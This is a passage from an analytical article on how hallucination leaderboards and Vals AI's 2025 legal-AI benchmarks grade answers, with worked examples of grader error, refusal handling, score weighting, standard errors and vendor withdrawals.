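For example, a grader might have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and the two models it grades might hallucinate in 3% and 10% of their summaries.

- For the better model, the grader catches 2.4 hallucinations per 100 summaries and wrongly flags 4.85 of the 97 sound ones. The observed rate is 7.3%.
- For the worse model, it catches 8 and wrongly flags 4.5 of the 90 sound ones. The observed rate is 12.5%.

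The second model's true hallucination rate is more than three times the first's, but its leaderboard rate would be less than twice as high. Two-thirds of the first model's flagged summaries would be false alarms. Testing more articles would not help, because the grader would keep making the same kinds of errors. With 7,731 articles, the random error on a rate of about 3% is already only around 0.2 points.

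Real graders differ from this one and from each other. The table gives the sensitivity and specificity of some of the graders discussed above. Where the researchers did not publish specificity, it is calculated from the figures they did publish.

| Grader | Texts | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | RAGTruth news summaries | 32% | 97% |
| HHEM-2.3 | Meeting summaries, shorter sources | 59% | 97% |
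| HHEM-2.3 | Meeting summaries, longer sources | 73% | 99% |
| FaithJudge | FaithBench, clear cases only | 81% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as LLM judge | TRIVIA+ answers | 82% | 71% |

The texts differ in difficulty, so the rows aren't a ranking. Still, on these sets HHEM rarely flagged a sound summary but missed many hallucinations. The LLM judges caught more hallucinations but also raised more false alarms.

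The leaderboard results suggest that HHEM-2.3 wrongly flags few of the sound summaries there. If it flagged 5% of them, even a model that never hallucinated would have an observed hallucination rate of 5%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's was 3.3%.

Running the formula backwards gives a rough estimate of the true rates. As an illustration, if HHEM-2.3 were as accurate on the leaderboard's articles as it was on the meeting summaries with longer sources, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3% would correspond to a true rate of about 2.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% to about 17%. With the figures for shorter sources, the true rates would be about 1% and 19%. In both cases the models rank in the same order, and the real gap is wider than the published one. But the estimate for Flash-Lite is about three times as high with the first set of figures as with the second, and possibly neither set applies to the leaderboard.

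All of this assumes the grader is equally accurate for every model. Suppose two models each hallucinate in 5% of their summaries, and the grader catches 80% of those cases for each. But it passes 98% of one model's sound summaries and only 93% of the other's, perhaps because the second paraphrases more freely. Their observed rates would be 5.9% and 10.7%, a gap caused entirely by the grader's errors. There is some evidence that accuracy does vary by model. Tamber and colleagues found that FaithJudge flagged too few summaries overall, especially from Command-R, Mistral and Qwen.

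### Why use an automatic grader at all

The main reason is volume. If a hundred models each summarise 7,731 articles, grading the resulting summaries, about 770,000 of them, would take one person more than 64,000 hours at five minutes each. Vals had far fewer answers to grade in February 2025, but still considered the 400-odd hours of manual work too slow and too expensive.

Vals also argued that people introduce errors, subjectivity and bias, whereas its automatic method applied the criteria consistently and so gave unbiased results. The criticism of human graders is fair, since trained annotators often disagree. But a consistent grader can still be biased, for example if it overlooks the same kind of error every time.

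LLM judges are not always consistent over time, either. Vectara ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 as judges with the same prompt template as an earlier study and got very different results. The values for precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (also called sensitivity) were nearly swapped. Vectara suspected that OpenAI had updated the models between the two studies. It also worried about an "echo chamber" when one LLM grades another. Speed was another concern, since a claim-by-claim judge running on GPT-4 could take 35 seconds to grade a text that HHEM graded in 0.6 seconds.

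The speed advantage is real, but the echo-chamber worry has less support in the later paper from Vectara's own researchers. In a comparison of three judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini slightly ahead of itself, while the other two judges ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first. This one small test gives no sign of judges favouring their own answers.

### A judge with an answer key

The LLM judge's task in the February 2025 Vals report was easier than HHEM's because the law firms had already supplied the right answers. Vals divided each of these reference answers into checks. For every check, it gave the judge the reference answer, the one element to look for and guidance on evaluating it. The judge returned a pass or a fail with an explanation.

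One task was to summarize new reporting rules for investment advisers in one paragraph. The lawyers' answer scored 75% because it left out the $5,000 threshold for reporting suspicious transactions. A narrow question like "does the answer mention this threshold?" leaves a judge much less room for error than "is everything in this summary supported?" Readers of the report can also see what the answer lacked, which a single HHEM score doesn't show.

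But a list of required elements doesn't cover what an answer adds. In one redlining question, the task was to identify the changes to a contract and explain their effect. The only change was a new clause. Harvey's assistant found it but also reported many changes that didn't exist. Vals noted that the long answer "did include the one true change". A check that looks for that change wouldn't fail the answer for inventing others, though a lawyer who relied on it would be badly misled.

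The February scores therefore measure how complete the answers were, not how often the products hallucinated. A product that scored 90% passed nine-tenths of the checks, but it may also have made any number of false statements.

This way of grading also favours long answers, since every extra sentence is another chance to pass a check and there is no general penalty for padding. Vals found that longer answers tended to score higher on some tasks. The lawyers, who wrote the shortest answers, lost marks for leaving things out. Asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach, they correctly said that it could but, unlike all the AI tools, did not mention that the other side sometimes had time to fix the problem. That was a real omission, since a client might need to know it.

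An answer key can also fail correct answers that take a different form. Vals had this problem with citations in EDGAR research. The firms' reference answers mostly linked to filings, and the automatic comparison failed a very large number of the tools' citations. Vals found that the same filing could have several web addresses, so it switched to comparing titles and dates. It then found that many filings also have more than one valid name. By then it was too late to find people to check every citation by hand, so Vals removed citations from the accuracy score and reported them separately.

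Scores also depend on what the judge reads. By default, CoCounsel answers in its own words and quotes the source exactly in footnotes. The data extraction task required the exact text, but Vals graded only the main answer, not the footnotes.

Vals called the LLM judge a reasonable approximation of human review that "is not sufficient to replace an expert human grader". It said more review by lawyers could verify the judge's accuracy over time. The report gives no figure for how often the judge and a lawyer would have agreed, so the formula above can't be applied to its scores.

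### What happens when only the failures get a second look

Vals had the failing scores reviewed a second time, and said that this helped it avoid errors that counted against participants. It did not mention a similar review of the passes. Reviewing only the failures would be understandable, because there are usually fewer of them and vendors are much more likely to complain about them, but it would leave mistaken passes in the score.

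Suppose a product's true accuracy is 80%, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of correct answers and wrongly passes 5% of incorrect ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge fails four of the 80 correct ones and passes one of the 20 incorrect ones, so the raw score is 77%. If reviewers then correct every wrongful failure but not the wrongful pass, the score rises to 81%.

The review helps in this example, since 81% is closer to the truth than 77%. But the corrected score can only be too high, while the raw score could have been too high or too low, depending on the product. The excess is larger for weaker products, because they have more wrong answers for the judge to pass by mistake. A product with a true accuracy of 50% would get a corrected score of 52.5%, while one with a true accuracy of 95% would get 95.25%.

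One or two points won't often change a purchase. But the errors a buyer most needs to know about are wrongful passes, which are wrong answers that the grader accepted as right. Checking a random sample of the passes would have given some idea of how many were wrong.

### Lawyers and librarians as graders

For its October report on legal research, Vals dropped automatic grading because the correct answer to a research question can vary so much. It recruited lawyers and law librarians to grade the answers instead, including people from Vanderbilt's AI Law Lab and Brigham Young University's law school. The smaller scale made this possible. There were 199 questions, each answered by four AI products and by lawyers, so reading every answer twice meant just under 2,000 readings.

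Before the evaluators saw the answers, Vals removed details that could identify the participant, such as links to a product's own database. It kept links to public sources so the evaluators could follow them. Each evaluator graded every participant's answer to a given question, so a strict evaluator was equally strict with all of them. At least two people graded each answer on three criteria, and Vals averaged their marks.

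The October evaluators had the law firms' reference answers but could use their own judgement when one had small mistakes or was incomplete. This meant they could accept a correct citation that didn't match the reference answer, whereas in February it could fail for that reason. Their definition of accuracy also required an answer to contain no incorrect elements, so an answer that found the right rule and then added a false one was supposed to lose marks. The October accuracy scores are therefore better evidence about false statements than the February ones.

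The grades are still imperfect evidence. Vals supplied reference answers to save the evaluators the time of researching the law themselves. Evaluators could easily see whether an answer agreed with the reference, but to catch a false statement on a point the reference didn't cover, they had to know the law already or look it up. Longer answers would contain more such points.

The blinding was probably incomplete too. The AI products tended to write long analyses and the lawyers short, direct answers, so an evaluator who had read a few sets could probably tell which answer came from a person. Removing names is therefore a more reliable guard against favouring one of the study's legal products over another, such as Alexi over Midpage, than against favouring people over AI or the reverse.

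Averaging two marks reduces the effect of one person's mistake but also hides disagreement. An answer that both evaluators thought half right gets the same mark as an answer that one thought entirely right and the other entirely wrong. Vals's description of the method includes no measure of how closely the evaluators agreed. Such a measure would have helped readers judge how much weight to give small differences between products.

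A third evaluator checked every zero but not the high marks. As in February, the extra scrutiny could mostly only raise scores. The effect should be smaller this time because at least two people had already read each answer. It may also have differed between the lawyers and the AI products. The lawyers ended up with fewer zeros, so the third evaluator probably spent more time on the products' answers. Vals does not say how many zeros that evaluator overturned.

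## How grades become a published score

Turning graded answers into a published score requires deciding how to treat missing answers, how much each question counts, and how to combine several grades into one number. In the February 2025 Vals report, one of these choices probably determined which product came first on a task.

### Answers that never arrive

Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate, so a model can lower its rate by refusing to summarize the hardest articles.

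- Model A summarises all 1,000 and hallucinates in 80 of them. Its hallucination rate is 8%.
- Model B refuses the 100 hardest articles and hallucinates in 50 of the other 900. Its hallucination rate is 5.6%.

Model B ranks higher. But if it would have hallucinated in 30 of the articles it refused, attempting every article would have given it 80 hallucinations, the same number as model A. The only published figure that reflects B's refusals is the answer rate, which is 100% for A and 90% for B. Vectara reports answer rates for this reason.

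Some buyers might still prefer model B. Users can easily notice a refusal but usually not a hallucination, so a hospital could send the refused documents to staff. The hallucination rate doesn't include the staff time this would take.

Together, the answer rate and the hallucination rate limit what a model's hallucination rate could have been if it had summarized every article. Model B's would have been 5% if all the summaries it refused to write had been sound, and 15% if none had. For a model that barely met the 95% answer rate required for Vectara's top-25 chart and had a hallucination rate of 3.3%, the rate across all articles could have been anywhere from 3.1% to 8.1%.

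Vectara's old leaderboard counted only the 831 documents that every model had summarised, so no model could improve its hallucination rate by skipping hard ones. The drawback was that a document blocked by one model's oversensitive content filter was dropped for all the others. Most models answered nearly everything. In the August 2025 list that Ecosyste.ms preserves, Kimi-K2-Instruct was joint sixth with a hallucination rate of 1.1%, but its answer rate was only 89.5%, which would have kept it off the new chart.

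Vectara also has to define what counts as a refusal. According to Tamber and colleagues, the old leaderboard counted any response of five words or fewer as a refusal, so a twelve-word refusal would have counted as a summary. The refusal sentence in the new prompt has seven words, so Vectara would need a different rule to detect it.

Unlike Vectara, Vals marked refusals down. In February, vLex's Vincent AI declined to answer when its database held too little material. Vals thought declining was better than hallucinating but said it lowered the product's scores. In the October study of legal research, substantively wrong answers and missing answers both got zero for accuracy.

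Missing answers were uncommon in October. Vals counted seven cases in which a product returned nothing for technical reasons, four for Counsel Stack and three for Midpage. In another 18 cases, a product reported that it could not find the right documents: eight each for Midpage and ChatGPT, and two for Alexi. Some of these responses earned partial credit, particularly when ChatGPT then answered from its built-in knowledge. ChatGPT only suggested places to look when asked about limits on campaign contributions, but the evaluators still gave it an average of half a point, "for unknown reasons".

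Vectara's rule can reward a model for refusing when it is unsure. Vals's rule can reward guessing instead, because a wrong guess scores no worse than a refusal, even though a lawyer would usually prefer the refusal.

### The February scores

The February report covers four products: Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey's assistant, and Oliver, from the start-up Vecflow. The table gives Vals's scores as percentages. A dash means that the product has no score for that task, because its vendor either did not enter the task or withdrew.

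| Task (questions / checks) | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Vincent AI | Harvey | Oliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction (30 / 204) | 71.1 ± 3.2 | 73.2 ± 3.1 | 69.2 ± 3.2 | 75.1 ± 3.2 | 64.0 ± 3.4 |
| Document questions (30 / 77) | 70.1 ± 5.2 | 89.6 ± 3.5 | 72.7 ± 5.1 | 94.8 ± 2.5 | 74.0 ± 5.0 |
| Summaries (20 / 197) | 50.3 ± 3.6 | 77.2 ± 3.0 | 58.9 ± 3.5 | 72.1 ± 3.2 | 62.4 ± 3.5 |
| Redlining (20 / 69) | 79.7 ± 4.8 | – | 53.6 ± 6.0 | 65.0 ± 5.0 | – |
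| Transcripts (30 / 54) | 53.7 ± 6.8 | – | 64.8 ± 6.5 | 77.8 ± 5.7 | – |
| Chronologies (10 / 118) | 80.2 ± 3.6 | 78.0 ± 3.8 | – | 80.2 ± 3.6 | 66.9 ± 4.3 |
| EDGAR research (100 / 100) | 70.1 ± 3.0 | – | – | – | 55.2 ± 3.3 |

For most tasks, Vals pooled the checks and reported the share each participant passed. On document questions, Harvey passed 73 of 77 checks (94.8%) and CoCounsel passed 69 (89.6%), so four checks separate first place from second.

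For data extraction, Vals instead scored each of the 30 questions and averaged those scores with equal weight. The equal weighting mattered a great deal because one question asked for 40 fields across three credit agreements. The percentages Vals reports for that question are consistent with a total of 120 fields, which would be well over half of the task's 204 checks. On that question, CoCounsel extracted 61.7% of the fields correctly, Vincent AI 40%, the lawyers 39.2%, Harvey 36.7% and Oliver 11.7%.

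With equal weights, that question made up one-thirtieth of the score, and Harvey finished two points ahead of CoCounsel. Pooling the checks would almost certainly have reversed the order. Assuming each participant did as well on the remaining 84 checks as it averaged on the other 29 questions, pooling would have given CoCounsel about 67%, and Harvey and the lawyers about 53% each. Equal weighting is the more sensible rule, since few firms spend most of their extraction time on credit agreements. But a firm that handles a lot of them should probably pay more attention to the one hard question than to the published ranking.

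Harvey's redlining score is uncertain because Vals gives it as 65.0% in the table and 59.4% in the text. The task average uses the higher figure, and so does Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025), a product page. The lower figure is more likely to be correct, because 41 checks out of 69 is 59.4%, and no whole number of checks out of 69 gives 65.0%. The product page is weak support for the higher figure because it lists Harvey's chronology score as 94.8%, which is its score for document questions. The report gives the chronology score as 80.2%.

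Averages across tasks can also mislead, even for a single product. CoCounsel's four scores average 79.5%, which is 11.6 points above the lawyers' average on the same tasks. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* describes this as a lead of more than 10 points on each task. CoCounsel led by 19.5 points on document questions and 26.9 on summaries, but by only 2.1 on data extraction, and it trailed the lawyers by 2.2 on chronologies.

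### How much the scores could move

A different set of questions would have produced different scores. To estimate by how much, Vals used formulas from a paper by Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error measures how far a score would typically move from one such sample to another. For n independent pass-or-fail marks and a score of p, it is

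standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the lawyers' chronologies, the standard error is √(0.802 × 0.198 / 118), or about 3.7 points, close to the 3.6 in the table. The printed ± figures are one standard error, although Vals calls them confidence intervals and cites Miller's formulas for both the standard error and a 95% interval. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 7 points here. A reader who takes ± 3.6 for a 95% margin will think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

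Two rows have further problems with their standard errors. For EDGAR research, 100 checks should give standard errors of 4.6 for the lawyers and 5.0 for Oliver, but Vals printed 3.0 and 3.3. For data extraction, most of the printed standard errors match a calculation based on 204 separate checks, but each score is an average over 30 questions. With 30 questions, the lawyers' standard error could be as high as 8 points.

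#### Checks that pass and fail together

The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. The 118 chronology checks came from only 10 questions, each about a single document, so a product that misreads a document or leaves out detail throughout will fail several checks at once. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for tests whose items come in groups, like this one. The clustered standard error equals the ordinary one if the marks within a group are unrelated, but if they always agree, each group counts as a single observation.

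Miller's method requires the mark for every check, which the Vals report doesn't include. A common approximation uses the average group size m and the correlation r between marks in the same group:

clustered standard error ≈ standard error × √(1 + (m − 1) × r)

The chronology task has 11.8 checks per question. If the marks within a question have a modest correlation of 0.2, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 10.8 × 0.2), or about 1.8, from 3.7 points to 6.5. The 95% margin then rises from 7 points to about 13. With so few groups, a more cautious calculation would replace the usual 1.96 with a larger value and give a margin of about 15 points. If the marks within a question always agreed, the margin would be about 25 points.

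The value of 0.2 is a guess, but the resulting multiplier is not extreme. Miller found that clustered standard errors on three widely used tests were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones. The largest ratio came from a reading test with many questions about each passage, which of the three tests is the most similar to a chronology with many checks on one document.

The next table applies the same assumption to some gaps a buyer might notice. A gap smaller than its margin could easily be due to the choice of questions.

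| Comparison | Gap (points) | 95% margin, independent checks | 95% margin, clustered (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey over lawyers, document questions | 24.7 | 11 | 13 |
| CoCounsel over lawyers, summaries | 26.9 | 9 | 15 |
| Harvey over lawyers, transcripts | 24.1 | 17 | 19 |
| Lawyers over Vincent AI, redlining | 26.1 | 15 | 18 |
| Vincent AI over lawyers, transcripts | 11.1 | 18 | 20 |
| Lawyers over Oliver, chronologies | 13.3 | 11 | 20 |
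| Harvey over CoCounsel, document questions | 5.2 | 8 | 10 |
| CoCounsel over Harvey, summaries | 5.1 | 9 | 14 |

The four largest gaps are well supported. Vals also wrote that both AI tools "far surpassed" the lawyers on transcripts, but there is too little evidence to say this of Vincent AI. These scores also don't show whether Harvey or CoCounsel is better at document questions or summaries.

These margins are somewhat too wide because the calculation assumes that the two participants in each comparison answered different questions. Miller advises comparing participants question by question. If both do worse on the same questions, much of the chance variation cancels out. A correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of marks would shrink the margins by roughly 30%, but the last four comparisons would still be inconclusive.

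A margin of error of this kind covers only the chance involved in selecting questions at random, which the law firms did not do. It does not cover the grading errors discussed earlier, or questions that don't resemble the buyer's own work.

### Three criteria, one total

In October, Vals weighted the evaluators' marks for accuracy at 50% of the total, authoritativeness at 40% and appropriateness at 10%. Authoritativeness means the quality of the cited sources, and appropriateness means whether a lawyer could pass the answer on to a client or colleague unchanged.

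The individual accuracy scores in the table come from LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), which reports 79% for Midpage. Vals reports a range of 78% to 81% for the legal products.

| Measure | Legal AI products | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% on average (Counsel Stack 81%, Alexi 80%, Midpage 79%) | 80% | 71% |
| Authoritativeness | 76% on average | 70% | below every AI product |
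| Weighted total | 74–78% for all four AI products, with Counsel Stack highest | within the same range | 69% |

The legal products had a higher average total than ChatGPT, but they were no more accurate on average. Their lead came mainly from citations. They scored six points higher on authoritativeness, which has a weight of 0.4, and this added 2.4 points to their total. Appropriateness could not have added much, since even a ten-point lead there would have added only one point.

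The size of that lead therefore depends on the weights. If Vals had ranked the products on accuracy alone, the legal group and ChatGPT would have tied. If sources had counted for 60% of the score, the citation advantage would have added 3.6 points. A litigator who must cite authorities in court might well prefer the 60% weight for sources, while an in-house lawyer who wants a quick view of whether a rule applies might prefer a ranking on accuracy alone.

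A weighted total also lets one quality make up for the lack of another, so a reader can't work out accuracy from the total alone. Under the published rubric, a wrong answer that cited the right authorities and read well could score 50%, with no points for accuracy, the full 40 for sources and the full 10 for presentation. A correct, well-written answer with no citations would score 60%. The first case must be rare, since an answer built on the right authorities will usually be at least partly right.

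With 199 questions, an accuracy score of 80% has a standard error of at most about 2.8 points, and partial credit probably makes it smaller. The differences of one to three points between the AI products could easily be due to chance. Their nine-point lead over the lawyers is slightly more than the largest plausible margin of error, about 8 points, so it is probably real for questions like these.

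Scores also vary by chance because the products can answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Vals submitted each question at least three times to reduce this variation, but it doesn't explain how it turned the responses into one grade. The repetition would have made the scores steadier if Vals averaged the grades, but not if it graded only one response.

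### What an 80% average can hide

Evaluators marked accuracy from 0 to 3 using Vals's rubric. A 3 means the answer is correct with at most minor omissions, and a 2 means it is correct with small errors or gaps. A 1 means the core of the answer is correct, but its faults are serious enough to cast doubt on the whole. A 0 means the answer is wrong or missing.

An average of 80% is 2.4 points out of 3. Very different sets of answers can produce that average, as in these three invented examples of 100 answers each.

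| Answers scoring 3 | Scoring 2 | Scoring 1 | Scoring 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 80% |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

The first product gives a wrong answer to one question in five. The second is never wholly wrong, but nearly a third of its answers are too unreliable to use without rework. The third product's answers are always right in substance but often need a small correction. All three have the same published accuracy of 80%, although a firm would treat them very differently. That score doesn't mean that 20% of the answers were hallucinations.

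The order of two scores can also mislead. A group that scored 2 on 87 answers and 3 on the other 13 would average 71%, the lawyers' figure, without a single wrong answer. That case is extreme, but some evidence suggests the real results leaned this way. The lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products and lost more of their marks through partial credit. Vals does not give the number of zeros for each participant. That number would help a buyer more than a more precise average, because a wrong answer can lose a case and a slightly incomplete one usually can't.

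### What the lawyers' scores mean

The February Lawyer Baseline came from independent lawyers recruited by Cognia Law, a legal services company. Vals asked for "average" lawyers with the right skills for each task. The lawyers received the same questions, documents and instructions as the AI tools, presented as an ordinary client assignment, and did not know they were taking part in a benchmark. They had two weeks to reply in writing and recorded how long each answer took.

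Keeping the lawyers unaware of the test was a good idea, since people who know they are competing with a machine may work differently. It also meant they wrote for a client, while the graders looked for a list of required elements. Vals suggests that the lawyers kept their answers short partly because they lacked the usual context, such as who would read the document and why. A lawyer who can't ask how much detail to include may reasonably choose less than the marking scheme requires.

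The 50.3% for summaries therefore means that the lawyers included about half of the elements on the law firms' lists, not that half of what they wrote was wrong. Some lost marks do reflect mistakes. When asked how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, at a deposition, they answered three, the number on the transcript's second page. Twelve pages later, two more lawyers say they represent Holmes as chief executive. Vincent AI was the only participant to catch this.

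The conditions were not quite equal on EDGAR research, because the lawyers could use Google and the regulator's search page. Those tools, as well as the lawyers' judgement, may have contributed to their 15-point lead over Oliver.

For the October study, Vals recruited lawyers from a US law firm who had experience in legal research. They could use any resource except generative AI and again had two weeks. LawNext reports that they averaged about 23 minutes per question, compared with seconds or minutes for the AI products.

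Vals does not say how many lawyers took part in either study. If only a few did, a different group might have scored quite differently. The ± figures don't include this source of error because they measure only uncertainty about the questions.

Some of the figures in the October comparison are also hard to reconcile. Vals reports that the AI products' average score was higher than the lawyers' on 75% of the questions, with an average lead of 31 points on those questions and an average deficit of 9 points where the lawyers were ahead. Those figures imply an overall lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the totals show a lead of 5 to 9 points. Vals must have calculated the margins in some other way that it does not explain, so the 31-point figure is best ignored.

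After the February report, many commentators said that AI was now better than lawyers, according to *Debunking the Myth* (2025) by Elevate, a legal services company with its own products. Elevate questioned that claim, and its earlier post, *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2025), asked whether the study's method justified the headlines. The method did not justify the claim that AI was better, because lawyers were clearly ahead of one tool on redlining and level with the best tool on chronologies, and the tasks left out advice, negotiation and anything that depends on knowing the client.

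The results support the narrower claim that, given a document and a single written question, the better tools produced more complete first answers than hired lawyers did, and much faster. In February, Vals found that the tools were between six and 80 times as fast. These results matter to a firm deciding who should write the first draft, though the firm saves less time if a lawyer then has to check every line.

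### Invented citations

Neither report states how often a product cited an authority that does not exist. The February study left out legal research, and its citation checks for EDGAR tested whether a product had found the right company filing.

The October evaluators had to consider whether sources were real, but that judgment is reported only as part of the authoritativeness score. Vals's rubric gives 3 for citations that include those in the reference answer, and 2 for valid but weaker ones, such as a lower court's decision when a higher court has also ruled. An answer gets 1 if it has some of the right citations but also has erroneous ones, or if it doesn't cite a source for a statement that clearly needs one, so an invented case and a missing citation can lead to the same score. An answer gets 0 if it cites nothing or if none of its citations help.

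The legal products' average of 76% is 2.28 points out of 3, which is consistent with anywhere from 0% to 36% of answers containing an invented case. The share is 0% if every lost mark came from citing real but second-best sources, and 36% if every lost mark came from answers that scored 1 because of an invented case. For ChatGPT, at 70%, the range is 0% to 45%. These limits assume that the evaluators caught every invented case and followed the rubric exactly. The actual shares are probably far below the upper limits, but the published scores aren't enough to establish that.

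Neither vendors nor critics can therefore cite either report as evidence of whether a product still invents cases. Vals could have checked this for its own questions with little extra work, because its evaluators were already judging whether the sources were valid. They needed only to record whether each answer cited an invented case, although 199 questions are few for measuring a rare fault.

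## Who takes part, who opts out and who withdraws

Vals published product scores in its two reports only with the vendor's permission. Each vendor approved the test, chose its own tasks, and could withdraw from one task or the whole study until publication. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI benchmarking* adds that vendors could see their results before deciding, so they could remove a bad score, on the understanding that Vals would make any withdrawal public.

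### Five withdrawals in February

The table shows what each vendor did in the February 2025 study. A dash means that the vendor did not enter the task.

| Vendor | Data extraction | Document questions | Summaries | Redlining | Transcripts | Chronologies | EDGAR research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | scored | scored | scored | – | – | scored | – |
| vLex | scored | scored | scored | scored | scored | withdrew | – |
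| Harvey | scored | scored | scored | scored | scored | scored | withdrew |
| Vecflow | scored | scored | scored | – | – | scored | scored |
| LexisNexis | withdrew | withdrew | withdrew | – | – | – | – |

The vendors made 25 entries and withdrew five. LexisNexis was the only vendor to drop out of the results entirely, and it withdrew after Vals had written the report. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* quotes a LexisNexis statement that the timing hadn't worked. The company had released a major upgrade of Lexis+ AI, with a new assistant called Protégé, and said this made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate".

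That may be true, since these products change quickly, but a vendor with a poor score would also have reason to say it. Legal IT Insider expected people to read the withdrawal, rightly or wrongly, as "a fairly damning indictment of its results". The scores are not public, so nobody outside the study can check whether they were poor. Vals gave no reason for Harvey's withdrawal from EDGAR research or vLex's from chronologies.

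Readers could easily miss Harvey's withdrawal. Vals marks it in a table, but the executive summary says Harvey "opted into six out of seven tasks", and Legal IT Insider reported that Harvey had opted into everything except EDGAR research. Anyone who read only those accounts would think Harvey had never entered the EDGAR task.

The withdrawal also weakened one of the study's findings. Vals wrote that none of the AI tools beat the lawyers on EDGAR research, and suggested that such tasks might still be too hard for legal AI. After Harvey withdrew, the evidence for this came from only one product, Oliver.

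### The big research vendors stay out

The absences mattered more in October, when the study tested legal research. LawNext reports that the three largest AI legal research platforms, those of Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and vLex, were missing from it.

Vals wrote that some vendors, which it did not name, had signed up for legal research as part of the first study but "chose not to be included" when it became a separate study. LexisNexis must have been one of them, because the February report says that it withdrew from everything except legal research. Spokespeople for LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters told LawNext that their companies had not opted in, but did not say why. vLex agreed to take part, then withdrew before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) also reported that at least one unnamed "big player" took part and then kept its results private.

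vLex's explanation was that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. There is something to this, since the single-question format left out the products' workflow features. In February Vals had tested Vincent AI's general assistant on redlining, not the workflow that vLex built for the job. But vLex had already been through that study when it agreed to the next one, so the general approach can't have come as a surprise. Artificial Lawyer was unimpressed by complaints of this kind, on the grounds that a company selling legal research should do well on legal research questions.

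Another complaint is about delay. Vals collected the answers in July and published in October, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* predicted that vendors would call this gap significant. Artificial Lawyer thought the argument fair but pointed out that the vendors who stayed faced the same delay.

The most persuasive reason Artificial Lawyer gives for opting out is that a famous brand has more to lose from a comparison, even if it falls short by only 1% on one measure. A near tie with Westlaw is good publicity for a start-up, but Westlaw gains almost nothing from it. A large vendor could therefore stay away even if it expected a good score. Start-ups have the opposite incentive, and Alexi (2025) noted when announcing its own results that many well-known legal technology companies had chosen not to participate.

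Vals considered its participants "suitably representative". Bob Ambrogi, who writes LawNext, thought the missing platforms weakened the study, though he didn't blame Vals. He is right about the comparison that drew the most interest, between ChatGPT and specialist legal products. Both scored 80% for accuracy, but the specialist products came from three companies founded in 2017, 2022 and 2023, so the tie is not evidence about products built on the Westlaw or Lexis databases.

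The comparison with lawyers is less sensitive to the missing platforms. If those three had taken part, they would have had to average 62% for accuracy to pull the six-product average down to the lawyers' 71%. That is possible, but it would mean these market leaders scored 18 points lower than their small competitors.

### Why Vals asks for permission

Vals defends seeking vendors' consent partly by contrasting its approach with the Stanford study. According to Legal IT Insider, the Stanford team tested products without their makers' consent or an official licence to do so. Rayan Krishnan, a co-founder of Vals, told the publication that it was important to get permission and full access to the products.

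A vendor that consents to a test can help the evaluator use its product correctly. The vendors gave Vals technical support, and in October, before collecting any answers, Vals checked with each vendor that the product's API worked as expected. Without that help, an outsider might choose the wrong setting and blame the product for the result.

Vendors are more likely to enter an unfamiliar test if they can withdraw, and Krishnan described getting everyone to join as a major "diplomatic mission". But Vals could get access to products without offering a right to withdraw. It could help vendors set up their products and still require them to agree, before the test, to let it publish every result. Fewer vendors would probably take part, but readers would know that no vendor had removed a score after seeing it.

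The consent rule also applies to products that anybody can subscribe to, such as ChatGPT. It was absent from the February study because, according to Legal IT Insider, its enterprise team wasn't interested. After that study, the most common request Vals received was to include general-purpose products. Vals did so in October, once OpenAI had agreed.

### Averages over different tasks

When vendors choose their tasks, comparing their overall averages can be misleading even if nobody withdraws. In February, Harvey averaged 80.6% on the four tasks CoCounsel entered, while CoCounsel averaged 79.5%. But Harvey also entered two other tasks, which lowered its overall average to 77.5%, two points below CoCounsel's.

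| Tasks included | CoCounsel | Harvey | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four tasks both products entered | 79.5% | 80.6% | 67.9% |
| Harvey's six tasks | – | 77.5% | 67.5% |

Harvey's average over six tasks is lower because it includes redlining (65.0%) and transcripts (77.8%), which CoCounsel skipped. Vals elsewhere gives Harvey's redlining score as 59.4%. If that figure is correct, Harvey's six-task average falls to 76.6% and CoCounsel's apparent lead grows to almost three points, but the average on the shared tasks does not change.

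Neither Harvey nor CoCounsel is clearly better on the tasks they shared. Harvey led on three of them and CoCounsel on summaries. Harvey's overall lead is about one point. The 95% margin of error on that lead is about 4.5 points, even with Vals's published standard errors, which are probably too small.

Comparing each product with the lawyers doesn't correct for the difficulty of the tasks here, because lawyers and AI tools find different tasks hard. Redlining, for example, was one of the lawyers' best tasks and Harvey's worst. The lawyers' averages on the two sets of tasks are almost the same, so the comparison still puts CoCounsel ahead. It led the lawyers by 11.6 points on its four tasks, while Harvey led them by 10.0 on its six. A buyer should compare two products only on tasks that both entered, preferably the ones the buyer needs.

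A withdrawal can raise an average in the same way. Harvey's overall figure covers only the tasks on which it agreed to publish its scores. Any EDGAR score below 77.5% would have lowered that figure, and the lawyers scored only 70.1% on that task, though this does not mean that Harvey did badly on it. A vendor could deliberately raise its average by dropping its weakest task.

### What withdrawals do to published scores

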